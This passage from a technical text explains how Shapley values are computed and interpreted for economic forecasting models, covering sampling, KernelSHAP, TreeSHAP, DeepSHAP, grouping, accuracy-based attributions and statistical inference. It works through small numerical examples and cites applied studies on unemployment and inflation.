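3. Replace the row's values with today's, one predictor at a time in the chosen order. Run the model after each replacement and credit the change to the predictor just replaced.
4. Repeat with new orders and rows, and average each predictor's credits.

The estimates are right on average but noisy. In the small model with independent predictors, expectations add 2 points in one order and 4 in the other, so the credit from a random order has a standard deviation of 1. After $K$ orders, the standard error is $1/\sqrt{K}$, which is 0.1 for 100 orders and 0.01 for 10,000, so halving it takes four times as many orders. Random background rows add further noise.

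With 122 predictors, one ordering of the predictors takes 123 forecasts per background row. Using 100 orderings with 100 background rows each takes about 1.2 million forecasts for one date and 825 million for 671 dates.

Sampling whole orders uses almost every forecast twice and makes the credits add up exactly. The original method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead samples separately for each predictor. That takes more forecasts per credit, but the analyst can take more samples for the predictors whose credits vary most. Chen and colleagues compared sampling methods on boosted-tree models whose exact Shapley values they knew. A regression method, described next, converged fastest on datasets with 10 and 79 predictors, but separate sampling did best on one with 280. They suspected that many of the 280 predictors hardly mattered, so the estimates for those predictors settled quickly. When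 they added 100 irrelevant predictors to the smallest dataset, the methods that adapt the number of samples to each predictor were affected least. A model with hundreds of lags, most of them unimportant, probably resembles the 280-predictor case.

A simple improvement is to use every order a second time in reverse. In the small model, one such pair gives the exact answer of 3 and 2. The same holds for any model whose interactions involve at most two predictors, because whichever of the two comes second in one order comes first in the other. Interactions among three predictors still leave some noise, because the last of the three is credited with the whole interaction and the middle one therefore receives none of it in either direction.

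### KernelSHAP: a regression on coalitions

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP treats the coalition values as data and fits an additive formula to them. It chooses the attributions $\phi_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_{S} w(S)\left[v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{j \in S}\phi_j\right]^2, \qquad w(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

subject to the condition that they add up to the forecast minus the baseline. The sum runs over all coalitions except the empty and the full one. With these weights, the solution is exactly the Shapley value.

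In the small model, the two remaining coalitions are $e$ alone, worth 4, and $g$ alone, worth 3, and they have equal weights. The regression minimises $(\phi_e - 2)^2 + (\phi_g - 1)^2$ subject to $\phi_e + \phi_g = 5$. Credits of 2 and 1 would fit perfectly but fall 2 points short of the total. Adding 1 to each makes up the shortfall with the smallest squared error and gives credits of 3 and 2.

With many predictors, the analyst samples coalitions in proportion to their weights and runs the regression on the sample. The weights favour very small and very large coalitions, so with 122 predictors the sample contains about 31 times as many coalitions of size 1 as of size 61. KernelSHAP works for any model and converges to the exact values given enough coalitions. Pairing helps here too, with each coalition matched to its complement, the coalition of all the other predictors.

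Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why pairing helps. They split the value function into an even part, which is the same for a coalition and its complement, and an odd part, which has the opposite sign:

$$v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S) + v(S^c)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(S^c)}{2}$$

Here $S^c$ is the complement of $S$. Only the odd part affects the Shapley values. In the even part, a predictor's contribution on joining $S$ is the negative of its contribution on joining the coalition of all other predictors outside $S$. The two coalitions have the same weight in the Shapley formula, so the contributions cancel. Sampling in pairs lets the regression separate the two parts and discard the even one.

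Their estimator, OddSHAP, uses this. It samples pairs of coalitions, fits boosted trees to the coalition values to find the largest odd interactions, and then runs the weighted regression with these interactions included. The regression has about one term for every ten sampled coalitions. They tested it on eight models with 14 to 101 players, explaining 30 predictions from each. The table shows mean squared errors for three of the models, with about 100 coalitions per player. Errors are comparable only within a row.

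| Model explained | Players | Sampled orders | Regression without interactions | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text network | 14 | 0.00062 | 0.000077 | 0.000046 |
| Health data, boosted trees | 79 | 0.0035 | 0.00062 | 0.000058 |
| Crime data, boosted trees | 101 | 2.7 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

The crime data are closest in size to a macroeconomic panel. The squared error from sampling orders is inversely proportional to the sample size, so matching OddSHAP on these data would take about 20 times as many coalitions. With 10,000 coalitions, adding the interactions cut the error of the plain regression by a factor of 6 to 62. However, six of the eight test models were boosted trees, and OddSHAP also uses boosted trees to select the interactions. On the two neural networks, another recent method was slightly more accurate. OddSHAP's running time also grows with the cube of the number of sampled coalitions,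 so Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of interactions when the sample is large.

### TreeSHAP and its two versions

For forests and boosted trees, the analyst can compute the marginal version exactly, without sampling orders. The interventional version of TreeSHAP compares today's row with one background row at a time and works through the leaves of each tree. A mixed row, with some values from today and some from the background, reaches a leaf only if it meets every condition on the way there. Suppose that for $a$ predictors on the path only today's value meets the conditions, and for $b$ predictors only the background value does. Mixed rows then reach the leaf only when all of the $a$ predictors are known and all of the $b$ predictors are missing. If the leaf's forecast is $c$, the Shapley values for this leaf are

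$$c\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!} \quad\text{and}\quad -c\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}$$

for each of the $a$ and each of the $b$ predictors. The other predictors get nothing.

Suppose a tree forecasts 2 when expectations are at most 1. When expectations are higher, it forecasts 4 if tightness is at most 1 and 7 otherwise. Both predictors equal 2 today and 0 in the background row. Reaching the leaf with 7 requires today's values of both predictors, so this leaf contributes 3.5 to each. Reaching the leaf with 4 requires today's expectations and the background's tightness, so this leaf contributes +2 to expectations and −2 to tightness. Reaching the leaf with 2 requires only the background's expectations, so this leaf contributes −2 to expectations. The Shapley values are therefore 3.5 for expectations and 1.5 for tightness, which add up to the difference between today's forecast and the background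 forecast, 7 − 2 = 5.

The program adds the results over all trees and averages over background rows. For the random forest of Medeiros and colleagues, with 500 trees, about 70 leaves per tree and 350 past months, this means about 12 million leaf calculations per date, each much faster to compute than a forecast. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) notes that the shap package limits this version to 100 background rows. Newer algorithms avoid comparing every date with every background row, but they need a preparation step that grows as $3^D$ with the depth $D$ of the trees. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reduces this to $2^D$. At a depth of 15, this is a reduction from about 14 million to 33,000, and the program ran 162 times faster than the best alternative.

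The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP needs no background rows. When it reaches a split on a missing predictor, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training dates that went each way. This accounts for some of the dependence between predictors, so it roughly estimates the conditional version. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) calls it the most widely used variant because it is fast, but adds that it can give different explanations for equivalent trees.

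The difference can be large. Suppose a tree forecasts 1 when two indicators are both high and 0 otherwise. On ten past dates, both were high four times, both were low four times, and each was high alone once. Today both are high. If the tree splits on the first indicator first, the path-dependent credits are 0.45 for the first indicator and 0.15 for the second. If it splits on the second indicator first, the credits are reversed, although the two trees always give the same forecast. The marginal version and the exact conditional version both give 0.3 to each indicator. A forest averages over many trees with different first splits, which reduces some of the effect of split order, but a forecaster should still find out which version a program uses before comparing two correlated series.

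### Approximations and exact bounds for neural networks

DeepSHAP, which the shap package offers as DeepExplainer, also compares today's row with one background row at a time. It runs both rows through the network and records how much each unit's input and output change from one row to the other. It then works backwards from the forecast, dividing each unit's change in output among its inputs in proportion to how much each contributed to the change in the unit's input. Finally, it averages the results over the background rows. This takes roughly one forward and one backward pass through the network per background row.

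The proportional rule is an approximation. Suppose a unit outputs $2x_1 + x_2 - 1$ when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Both inputs go from 0 in the background row to 1 today, so the output rises from 0 to 2. The proportional rule gives $x_1$ two thirds of the rise, or 1.33, and $x_2$ the remaining 0.67. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is 1.5, the average of the 1 it adds if it changes first and the 2 it adds if it changes second, which leaves 0.5 for $x_2$. In a deep network such errors accumulate from layer to layer, and Chen and colleagues classify the method as biased. Using more background rows doesn't remove the bias.

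Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, compute limits that are certain to contain the exact Shapley value. Their algorithm starts with all coalitions in one block. It feeds the whole range of possible inputs through the network, layer by layer, to get a lower and an upper limit on the output for any coalition in the block. It then splits the block by whether a chosen predictor is known or missing, and computes tighter limits for each part. Multiplying the limits by the blocks' Shapley weights gives limits on every attribution. The algorithm keeps splitting the blocks that contribute most to the remaining gap between the limits, and the analyst can stop it at any point.

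They tested it on networks trained on standard datasets, with 100 background rows. With up to 20 predictors, going through every coalition was faster. Above that, the standard program ran out of memory, while theirs found exact values for up to 25 predictors, in a median of 316 seconds for the largest. On a dataset with 60 predictors, it took 13 seconds to narrow each attribution to within 10 percent of the network's output, but on three datasets with fewer predictors it could not find tight limits at all. A 10 percent margin is also wide for a forecaster, because with an inflation forecast of 4 percent it is 0.4 points either way, more than many predictors contribute. The method is more useful for checking quicker estimates on a few dates.

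Another approach changes the network so that it can forecast with inputs missing. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHAPformer and uses it to forecast electricity demand in southwestern Germany for each hour of the coming week. SHAPformer is a Transformer, a neural network that combines its inputs using weights it computes from them, and it sets the weights of missing inputs to zero. During training, each group of inputs is hidden with probability one half, so the network learns to forecast from any subset of the groups. Computing Shapley values then takes one run per coalition and no background rows.

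The standard method, which samples orders of the inputs, would take 4,368,000 model runs to explain one forecast from 2,184 inputs. Putting the inputs into 13 groups cuts this to 26,000. In tests, grouping reduced the time from 484 seconds to 3.5, which was most of the total reduction, and SHAPformer reduced it further to 0.6. On simulated data with 14 groups and a larger network, however, SHAPformer took 21.9 seconds and grouped sampling took 7.8, although SHAPformer evaluated every coalition while grouped sampling used only ten orders, each in both directions.

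SHAPformer's forecast errors were about 1 percent larger than those of an ordinary Transformer, and training took more than ten times as long. Because the network is trained to forecast as accurately as possible from whichever inputs it is given, its attributions are closer to conditional Shapley values than to marginal ones. SHAPformer was trained on years of hourly data. With 269 quarters, a network trained to forecast from thousands of different subsets of inputs would probably lose more accuracy.

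### Estimating conditional averages

For the conditional value function, the analyst must estimate the average forecast given the known predictors for each coalition. Assuming that the predictors are normally distributed gives a formula for the distribution of the missing ones, but with 122 predictors the analyst must estimate 7,503 variances and covariances. Another option is to train a model that generates plausible values for the missing predictors. The analyst can also regress the model's forecasts on the known predictors. Each coalition needs only one regression for all dates, so nine groups of predictors take 510 regressions per fitted model (the empty and full coalitions need none). Re-estimating the model in each of 671 months raises the total to about 342,000.

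Running so many regressions with the more flexible methods used to be impractical. Olsen and Christensen use TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. It takes a whole small dataset as input and returns predictions without further training. They compared it with existing methods on simulated data and on five real datasets with 7 to 14 predictors. On the abalone dataset, TabPFN was 3.3 percent more accurate than the best earlier method and took 4 minutes instead of about 12 hours, though on a faster type of processor. On the largest dataset, it took 3 days instead of 35 and was slightly less accurate.

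TabPFN did less well when the model to be explained was a random forest, whose forecasts move in jumps. On a wine dataset, its lowest error was 0.129, compared with 0.071 for random forest regressions and 0.145 for assuming independence. Olsen and Christensen recommend a regression method that resembles the model being explained. This matters in economic forecasting, where random forests are among the most common nonlinear models. According to the *shapr* documentation, the method can also vary with the coalition. Simple models may be enough to fill in a few missing predictors from many known ones, but filling in many from a few requires more flexible models.

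### Grouping predictors, and what it hides

Treating groups of predictors as the players reduces the number of coalitions from $2^M$ for $M$ predictors to $2^G$ for $G$ groups. *groupShapley* (2021) gives the example of 50 predictors in five groups, where grouping reduces the computation by a factor of more than $10^{13}$. The four properties of the Shapley value still hold for groups.

In forecasting, the most natural group is a series with all its lags and averages. This turns the 980 predictors of the quarterly panel into 245 players. Using FRED-QD's 14 groups as players instead leaves 16,384 coalitions. Grouping lags also avoids impossible histories, because when past inflation is missing from a coalition, all its lags and averages come from the same past date and are consistent with each other.

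Grouping hides the separate attributions within the group. In the earlier forecast with the terms $1.4x_t - 0.5x_{t-1}$, if inflation was one point above its mean in both quarters, the separate attributions are 1.4 and −0.5 and the grouped attribution is 0.9. The single number is easier to read, but a model that responded only to the current quarter, with a coefficient of 0.9, would give the same number. Similarly, a group of prices can have an attribution of zero because energy adds a point and food subtracts one.

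Naviglio and Lillo (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Price—Trade Dynamics*, trained a neural network to forecast stock returns and trading volumes from their own lags. The attributions were largest for the most recent lags. Naviglio and Lillo also showed that the effect of past volume flattens as volume grows, and that it depends on whether the previous trade moved the price. They used these patterns to write a short equation that forecast about as well as the network. A single attribution for all lags of volume would not have shown which lags to include.

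A group's credit can also differ from the sum of its members' credits. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) points out that grouped Shapley values share interactions among the groups. An interaction between one of 20 price series and one wage series is therefore split equally between the price group and the wage group. In the earlier example with a product of three predictors, grouping two of them cut their joint credit from two thirds to half. Because the grouping affects the credits, the forecaster should choose the groups before looking at the results.

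Owen values, which Hertel and colleagues use, restore some of the detail. They first divide the forecast among the groups and then divide one group's credit among its members, with each of the other groups either entirely known or entirely missing. Splitting one of nine groups into four lags takes $2^8 \times 2^4 = 4{,}096$ coalitions, or about 410,000 forecasts with 100 background rows. This is feasible for the group that matters most on a particular date.

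### Checking the calculation

A simple check is the efficiency residual, the difference between the sum of the attributions and the forecast minus the baseline. A large residual can mean that the sample was too small, that the baseline comes from different rows, or that the program explained log odds instead of probabilities. A residual of zero doesn't show that the individual attributions are right. Running through whole orders and KernelSHAP both give the right total however few samples they use, and so does DeepSHAP's proportional rule, which split the rise of 2 in the example above wrongly. Some programs also spread any residual equally over the predictors. Chen and colleagues note that this never moves the estimates further from the exact values overall, but it hides the original residual, so it is better to record that first.

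The forecaster can check the sampling noise by repeating the calculation with different random draws and the same background rows. Suppose the Shapley values are 0.30 points for energy prices and 0.25 for wages, and each varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference of 0.05 then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so one run does not establish which matters more. Chen and colleagues suggest sampling until further draws are unlikely to change the ranking. Repeated runs measure only the noise from the algorithm, not the uncertainty from having a single short history.

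Using too few background rows also causes error. In the small model with independent predictors, the forecast has a standard deviation of 1.22, so an average over 100 random rows has a standard error of 0.12. The attributions add up to the forecast minus this average, so their sum has the same error. Using all 671 months removes it. With nine groups, this takes about 344,000 forecasts per date and 230 million in total, or under 40 minutes at 100,000 forecasts per second. If that is too slow, a smaller set of rows should still cover the whole period, because the first 100 months of a panel that starts in 1959 end in 1967. Chen and colleagues suggest choosing a small set by clustering similar dates. They also recommend reporting the value function, the background rows, the estimation method and evidence of convergence with any published Shapley values.

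## From single forecasts to the whole model and its accuracy

A set of Shapley values explains one forecast. With nine groups of predictors and 671 months, a forecaster has to condense 6,039 values to describe the model as a whole. Every summary loses information, and the usual ones don't show whether a predictor made the forecasts more accurate.

### Summarising many dates

The most common summary is the mean absolute Shapley value. For predictor $j$ and $T$ dates it is

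$$I_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |\phi_{jt}|$$

Without the absolute value, the summary would be exactly zero for every predictor if the analyst used the marginal value function and the explained dates also served as background rows. In that case, a coalition and its complement have the same value when averaged over all dates, and Shapley values depend only on the differences in value between coalitions and their complements.

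In the three months from the partial dependence example, with expectations at 2 throughout, the Shapley values were 1, 2 and 3 for expectations and −2, 0 and 2 for tightness. The mean absolute values, 2 for expectations and 1.33 for tightness, don't show that tightness lowered the forecast in one month and raised it in another.

They also don't show when a predictor mattered. Suppose house prices add 2 points to an unemployment forecast in ten months around a recession and nothing in the other 390, while the oil price moves the forecast by 0.05 points every month. Both have a mean absolute contribution of 0.05 points. The root mean square, which gives more weight to large contributions, is 0.32 for house prices and 0.05 for oil.

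A scatter plot shows each date separately, with the predictor's value on the horizontal axis and its Shapley value on the vertical axis. For an additive model, the dots lie on the centred partial dependence curve. Interactions spread them vertically. In the small model with independent predictors, the Shapley value of expectations is $e + 0.25eg$, so the dots at $e = 2$ run from 1 when $g = -2$ to 3 when $g = 2$.

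Analysts often draw a smooth curve through the dots, which removes this spread. The curve also depends on the correlation between predictors. When the correlation is 0.8, the marginal Shapley value of expectations is $e + 0.25eg - 0.2$. Since $g$ averages $0.8e$ for a given $e$, the curve is $e + 0.2e^2 - 0.2$, which is the centred ALE curve for this model.

Another option is to divide each absolute Shapley value by the sum for that date, which gives the predictor's share. Shares are easy to compare over time, but they leave out the size of the contributions, so 0.02 and 0.01 points give the same shares as 2 points and 1 point. Averaging shares also gives months with small contributions as much weight as months with large ones. Suppose two predictors contribute 0.03 and 0.01 points in one month and 1 and 3 points in the next. Their average shares are 50 percent each, but the second predictor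 accounts for about 75 percent of the total absolute contributions.

A chart that stacks signed contributions by date shows both their size and their sign. If the forecaster re-estimates the model between dates, part of the change from one bar to the next comes from the new estimates. Explaining the same date with both the old and the new model shows how large that part is.

### A workflow for forecasting unemployment

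Buckmann and Joseph (2022) used several of these summaries in a Bank of England working paper, an earlier version of *An Interpretable Machine Learning Workflow with an Application to Economic Forecasting*. They forecast the change in the US unemployment rate over the coming year from ten FRED-MD series covering 1959 to 2019, which they picked by hand to represent different parts of the economy. The series were industrial production, consumption, personal income, the S&P 500 share index, business loans, a short-term interest rate, consumer prices, the oil price, the money stock and the latest yearly change in unemployment.

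Each model made 359 forecasts, for January 1990 to November 2019, using only earlier data. Buckmann and Joseph refitted the machine-learning and multi-predictor linear models every 12 months on 30 random resamples of past data and averaged the results. They repeated this with ten random seeds and averaged again. The table shows mean absolute errors in percentage points for the main models. Support vector regression fits a smooth function while ignoring small errors, and the autoregression uses only past unemployment.

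| Model | 1990–2019 | 1990s | From September 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.559 | 0.460 | 0.718 |
| Support vector regression | 0.565 | 0.470 | 0.709 |
| Random forest | 0.581 | 0.472 | 0.762 |
| Neural network | 0.589 | 0.468 | 0.762 |
| Autoregression, one lag | 0.608 | 0.472 | 0.811 |
| Ridge regression | 0.639 | 0.497 | 0.886 |

Most of the machine-learning advantage comes from the period after the financial crisis. Gradient boosting cut the error by 8 percent relative to the autoregression, with a p-value of 0.063. This p-value overstates the evidence because the test treated the errors of overlapping forecasts as unrelated. When Buckmann and Joseph allowed for a 12-month overlap, they found no significant difference between the random forest and the autoregression.

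Four predictors made up 76 percent of gradient boosting's average Shapley shares: industrial production (22 percent), the S&P 500 (19), consumption (18) and past unemployment (17). In ridge regression, the S&P 500's share was 32 percent and past unemployment's was only 3 percent.

The scatter plots help explain the difference. In the gradient boosting model, the forecast is highest after a moderate rise in unemployment and lower after a large one, probably because large rises tend to come late in recessions. A straight line cannot fit this hump. Business loans show the opposite shape, since very weak and very strong growth both raise the forecast. Large falls in share prices raise it a lot, while large gains lower it only a little. All four machine-learning methods produced similar shapes, so the shapes are less likely to be an artifact of one algorithm.

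For each month in these plots, Buckmann and Joseph used the models whose resamples left that month out. Those models were fitted to later months as well as earlier ones, so the plots do not show what a forecaster would have seen at the time. The resamples probably also included the months on either side, when the yearly change in unemployment was nearly the same. Gradient boosting's error was only 0.431 in this exercise, compared with 0.559 in the forecasting test. The plotted lines are cubic curves fitted to the dots, so they would smooth over a sudden threshold.

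The forecasts became harder to explain with more predictors. When Buckmann and Joseph used all 97 series without missing values, the random forest's error fell from 0.58 to 0.55, but its ten most important series accounted for only 41 percent of the total importance. Reaching 80 percent took 39 series, and the methods no longer agreed on the shapes of the relationships. Compressing the 97 series into two common factors cut the errors of three of the models to 0.52, but the factors are hard to interpret because many unrelated series feed into each one.

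### Importance for the forecast and importance for accuracy

The summaries so far use the model's forecasts but not the outcomes, so a predictor can rank first by pushing the forecasts in the wrong direction. Permutation importance also uses the outcomes, by measuring how much the forecast error rises when the analyst shuffles one predictor's values. In the random forest, the short-term interest rate ranked higher on this measure than on Shapley shares.

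Buckmann and Joseph traced the disagreement by changing one thing at a time. The ranking from shuffling moved closer to the Shapley ranking when they measured how much shuffling a predictor changed the forecast instead of the error. It also agreed with the Shapley ranking when they kept the error but used models trained on data from the whole period. The measures therefore seem to have diverged because the predictors' relationship with unemployment changed between the training and test periods.

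Permutation importance is limited because it alters one column at a time and its values don't add up to the total error. *The Anatomy of Out-of-Sample Forecasting Accuracy* (Borup, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, 2022) proposed the performance-based Shapley value, which divides the error among the predictors. The value of a coalition of predictors is the out-of-sample loss, such as the mean squared error, of the forecasts made when only those predictors are known. A predictor's credit is the average change in the loss when that predictor becomes known, so a negative credit means the predictor improved the forecasts. The credits and the loss of the baseline forecast add up to the model's loss.

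Suppose that in the small model with independent predictors, $e$ and $g$ are both 2 on two dates. The forecast is 7 both times, but inflation turns out to be 4 on one date and 8 on the other. The forecast is 2 with nothing known, 4 with only $e$ known and 3 with only $g$ known, which gives these squared errors:

| Outcome | Nothing known | Only $e$ known | Only $g$ known | Both known | Credit to $e$ | Credit to $g$ |
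|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 9 | +2 | +3 |
| 8 | 36 | 16 | 25 | 1 | −22 | −13 |
| Average | 20 | 8 | 13 | 5 | −10 | −5 |

The ordinary Shapley values are 3 for expectations and 2 for tightness on both dates. On the first date both predictors made the forecast worse, and tightness reduced its accuracy more although it moved the forecast less. On the second date both predictors made the forecast better. If the forecaster has already computed the forecasts for all coalitions to get the ordinary Shapley values, measuring these effects on accuracy requires only the outcomes and no further runs of the model.

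The method also works for other measures of success. *The Anatomy of Machine Learning-Based Portfolio Performance* (Goulet Coulombe, Rapach and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to divide an investment portfolio's performance among the predictors behind its return forecasts.

Borup and colleagues compare the performance-based values with two measures of a predictor's importance for the forecast, one for the in-sample fitted values and one for the out-of-sample forecasts. In an application to US inflation, they find important discrepancies between a predictor's in-sample importance and its contribution to out-of-sample accuracy. The 2024 revision averages in-sample importance over all the models fitted as the sample grows, and adds a score for how well the ranking of predictors by in-sample importance agrees with their ranking by contribution to accuracy.

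Their simulations examine three possible sources of the discrepancies: overfitting, structural breaks and changes in how volatile the predictors are. A linear model with independent predictors shows how each one works. If the estimated coefficient is $b$, the true coefficient out-of-sample is $\beta$ and the predictor has variance $\sigma^2$, including the predictor changes the mean squared error by

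$$\sigma^2(b^2 - 2\beta b)$$

This is also its performance-based Shapley value. A negative value means the predictor helps, which happens only if the true effect has the same sign as the estimate and is more than half as large as the estimate. The table applies the formula to normally distributed predictors that all have an in-sample variance of 1.

| What happens | Mean absolute Shapley value in-sample | Mean absolute Shapley value out-of-sample | Change in squared error out-of-sample |
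|---|---|---|---|
| The effect of 0.5 persists | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.25 |
| Overfitting: an estimate of 0.1 is pure noise | 0.08 | 0.08 | +0.01 |
| Structural break: the effect of 0.5 disappears | 0.40 | 0.40 | +0.25 |
| The effect persists and the predictor becomes twice as volatile | 0.40 | 0.80 | −1.00 |

Ordinary Shapley values computed out-of-sample therefore reveal the change in volatility but not the overfitting or the break. In the last two cases, the predictor moves the forecast by as much as before, and the forecaster can tell that it no longer should only by comparing the forecasts with the outcomes. Guarding against overfitting therefore requires a measure based on the loss, although out-of-sample Shapley values are sometimes presented as a safeguard.

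### Testing Shapley values against outcomes

Economists usually judge a predictor by whether its regression coefficient differs significantly from zero. For models without coefficients, Joseph (2019), in *Parametric inference with universal function approximators*, suggests regressing the outcomes on the model's Shapley values:

$$y_t = \phi_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{n} \beta_k\,\phi_{kt} + \varepsilon_t$$

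Here $\phi_0$ is the baseline. If $\beta_k = 1$, the outcome moves one for one with the predictor's contribution, as it should. A coefficient above 1 means that the model understates the predictor's effect, and one between 0 and 1 means that it overstates it. Under the null hypothesis, $\beta_k \leq 0$, the contributions are noise or have the wrong sign. The test is one-sided because the Shapley values already include the sign of the effect. For a linear regression evaluated on its estimation sample, every $\beta_k$ equals 1.

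Buckmann and Joseph ran this regression on gradient boosting's out-of-sample forecasts. The table shows some of the results.

| Predictor | Average Shapley share | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 22% | 1.13 | 0.000 |
| S&P 500 | 19% | 0.94 | 0.000 |
| Past unemployment | 17% | 1.44 | 0.000 |
| Short-term interest rate | 6% | 4.27 | 0.000 |
| Oil price | 4% | 0.30 | 0.387 |
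| Consumer prices | 2% | 0.27 | 0.438 |
| Money stock | 2% | −8.47 | 1.000 |

Six of the ten predictors were significant, and together they made up 89 percent of the Shapley shares. The interest rate had a small share but a coefficient above 4, so the outcomes moved about four times as much as its contributions. A ranking by share would have hidden the interest rate's potential. In the ridge regression, past unemployment had a coefficient of 9.8.

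Rejecting the null hypothesis doesn't establish that a predictor improves the forecasts. If its contributions average zero and are uncorrelated with those of the other predictors, including it changes the mean squared error by the variance of its contributions times $1 - 2\beta_k$. The predictor therefore helps only if its coefficient exceeds 0.5, and a forecaster who cares about accuracy should test against that value. A coefficient of 0.3 can be highly significant in a long sample, yet the forecasts would be better without the predictor, or with its contributions scaled down to 30 percent.

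Buckmann and Joseph report each predictor's share with significance stars and a plus or minus sign, so the table resembles an ordinary regression table. The sign comes from a linear regression of the outcome on the predictor. The sign is appropriate for the S&P 500 but misleading for past unemployment, whose effect rises and then falls.

The test is valid only if the model did not use the test dates in estimation and its Shapley values converge to their true counterparts fast enough. Joseph translates the second condition into a limit on the size of the test sample. If the model's error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of training dates, the test sample should not exceed the square root of that number, which is 20 months for 400 months of training data. The limit is asymptotic, so it is only a rough guide, but 359 test months far exceed it.

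Joseph gets around the limit by splitting the data randomly into many parts, testing on each part in turn and taking the median result. This works for independent observations, which the paper assumes. With monthly data, a random split puts neighbouring months in both the training and test data, so the model is trained on outcomes close to those it is tested on. Forecasters who test only on later dates avoid this problem, but their p-values may be too small.

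### Revised data and price microdata

Two inflation studies from 2026 apply out-of-sample Shapley values, one to forecasts and the other to accuracy. Agyekum and Obese re-estimated a random forest every month and explained only its next three-month-ahead forecast, which gave 208 sets of Shapley values. For comparison, they fitted one forest to the whole sample and explained the same data. The table shows mean absolute Shapley values in percentage points of inflation.

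| Predictor | First-published data, in-sample | First-published data, out-of-sample | Revised data, in-sample | Revised data, out-of-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPI inflation | 0.761 | 0.834 | 0.331 | 0.223 |
| PCE inflation | 0.035 | 0.039 | 0.546 | 0.778 |
| Payroll growth | 0.655 | 0.332 | 0.600 | 0.214 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.025 | 0.107 | 0.012 | 0.072 |

The shift from CPI to PCE inflation on revised data appears in-sample as well as out-of-sample. Payroll growth looks two to three times as important in-sample as out-of-sample. Overfitting may be one reason, but the out-of-sample figures also average over many models, some fitted to as little as five years of data.

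These importances describe a forecast that was less accurate than a simple benchmark. On first-published data, the random forest's root mean squared error was 0.92 points, compared with 0.81 for assuming that inflation would stay where it was. A high value for CPI inflation shows that the forest used it, but the benchmark made a more accurate forecast from it.

*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* tests whether individual price quotes improve forecasts of UK inflation. It combines three forecasts of monthly inflation, weighting them by their recent accuracy. Boosted trees produce one from about 90,000 price quotes a month, covering 1996 to 2024, and another from macroeconomic series. The third uses only past inflation. Adding the price-quote forecast to the other two cut the mean absolute error by 2.9 percent in 2020–2024, averaged over horizons of 1 to 24 months, but made it slightly larger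 in 2015–2019.

To find out where the gain came from, the study divides the inputs of the price-quote forecast into five groups and computes the error for all 32 coalitions. Positive numbers in the table are percentage reductions in the error.

| Group | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prices that did not change | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Middle of the distribution of price changes | −0.78 | 0.68 |
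| Largest price increases | −0.20 | 0.77 |
| Largest price cuts | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Calendar month | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| Total | −0.40 | 2.91 |

The largest contribution comes from indicators for the calendar month, which contain no price information. The study argues that they help in combination with the price quotes, since the two other forecasts already account for seasonality. That is plausible, but just over a third of the gain from "microdata" is still attributed to these indicators. The averages over horizons also hide changes in sign. Large price cuts helped most at horizons of 11 to 14 months but made the forecasts worse beyond about 16 months.

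The study retrains the boosted trees for each coalition, whereas a performance-based Shapley value keeps the fitted model and hides some of its predictors. A retrained model can recover some of the missing information from the remaining groups. The study's credits therefore measure how valuable each group of data is to a forecaster, while credits from a fixed model measure how well that model uses the group. Retraining usually takes a lot of computation, but the study reuses the settings chosen for the full model, so the whole decomposition takes only about 1.3 times as long as training that model once.

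### How uncertain the summaries are

An importance ranking usually comes without a margin of error, even though it depends on a short history. Part of the uncertainty comes from fitting the model. Across Buckmann and Joseph's ten random seeds, the gap between the highest and lowest forecast for the same month averaged 0.27 points for the neural network, 0.14 for the random forest and 0.05 for ridge regression. The attributions therefore vary too. Averaging over seeds reduces both this variation and the sampling noise from the algorithms that compute Shapley values.

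Extra months add limited precision because neighbouring months resemble each other. If a predictor's absolute Shapley value has a correlation of 0.9 from one month to the next, and the correlation decays geometrically at longer lags, its mean over 359 months is only as precise as the mean of 19 independent observations. The usual standard error, which assumes independence, is then too small by a factor of more than four.

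The block bootstrap allows for this. The analyst draws blocks of consecutive months at random, with replacement, until the artificial sample is as long as the original, and then recomputes the summary. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how much the summary varies. The blocks should be longer than the forecast horizon. With 24-month blocks, 359 months contain only about 15 blocks, so the intervals are rough too.

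Resampling Shapley values that are already computed takes seconds, but it treats the fitted models as given. To include estimation uncertainty, the analyst has to refit the model to each artificial sample. At ten minutes per fit, 1,000 refits take about a week for a single forecast date. The analyst should construct the lags before drawing blocks, because otherwise the first months of each block would have lags from an unrelated period.

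*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* uses a related method to test the total gain in accuracy. It multiplies each month's deviation from the average gain by a random number, and gives neighbouring months similar random numbers if a preliminary test finds that the gains are correlated over time. The gain was significant in 2020–2024 (p = 0.001) but not in 2015–2019 (p = 0.548). The preliminary test found no correlation in either period, but each has only 60 months, too few to rule it out. The study gives no intervals for the five groups, so it isn't clear whether the contribution of 0.77 from large price increases really exceeds the 0.53 from large cuts.

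Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, address the harder question of how important a predictor is in the true relationship, which the fitted model only estimates. Averaging the absolute Shapley values of the fitted model gives a biased answer. For example, if a predictor has no true effect but estimation error gives it contributions of 0.1 or −0.1, its mean absolute Shapley value is 0.1 instead of zero. The usual confidence intervals would be valid only if the model converged to the true relationship faster than is possible in practice.

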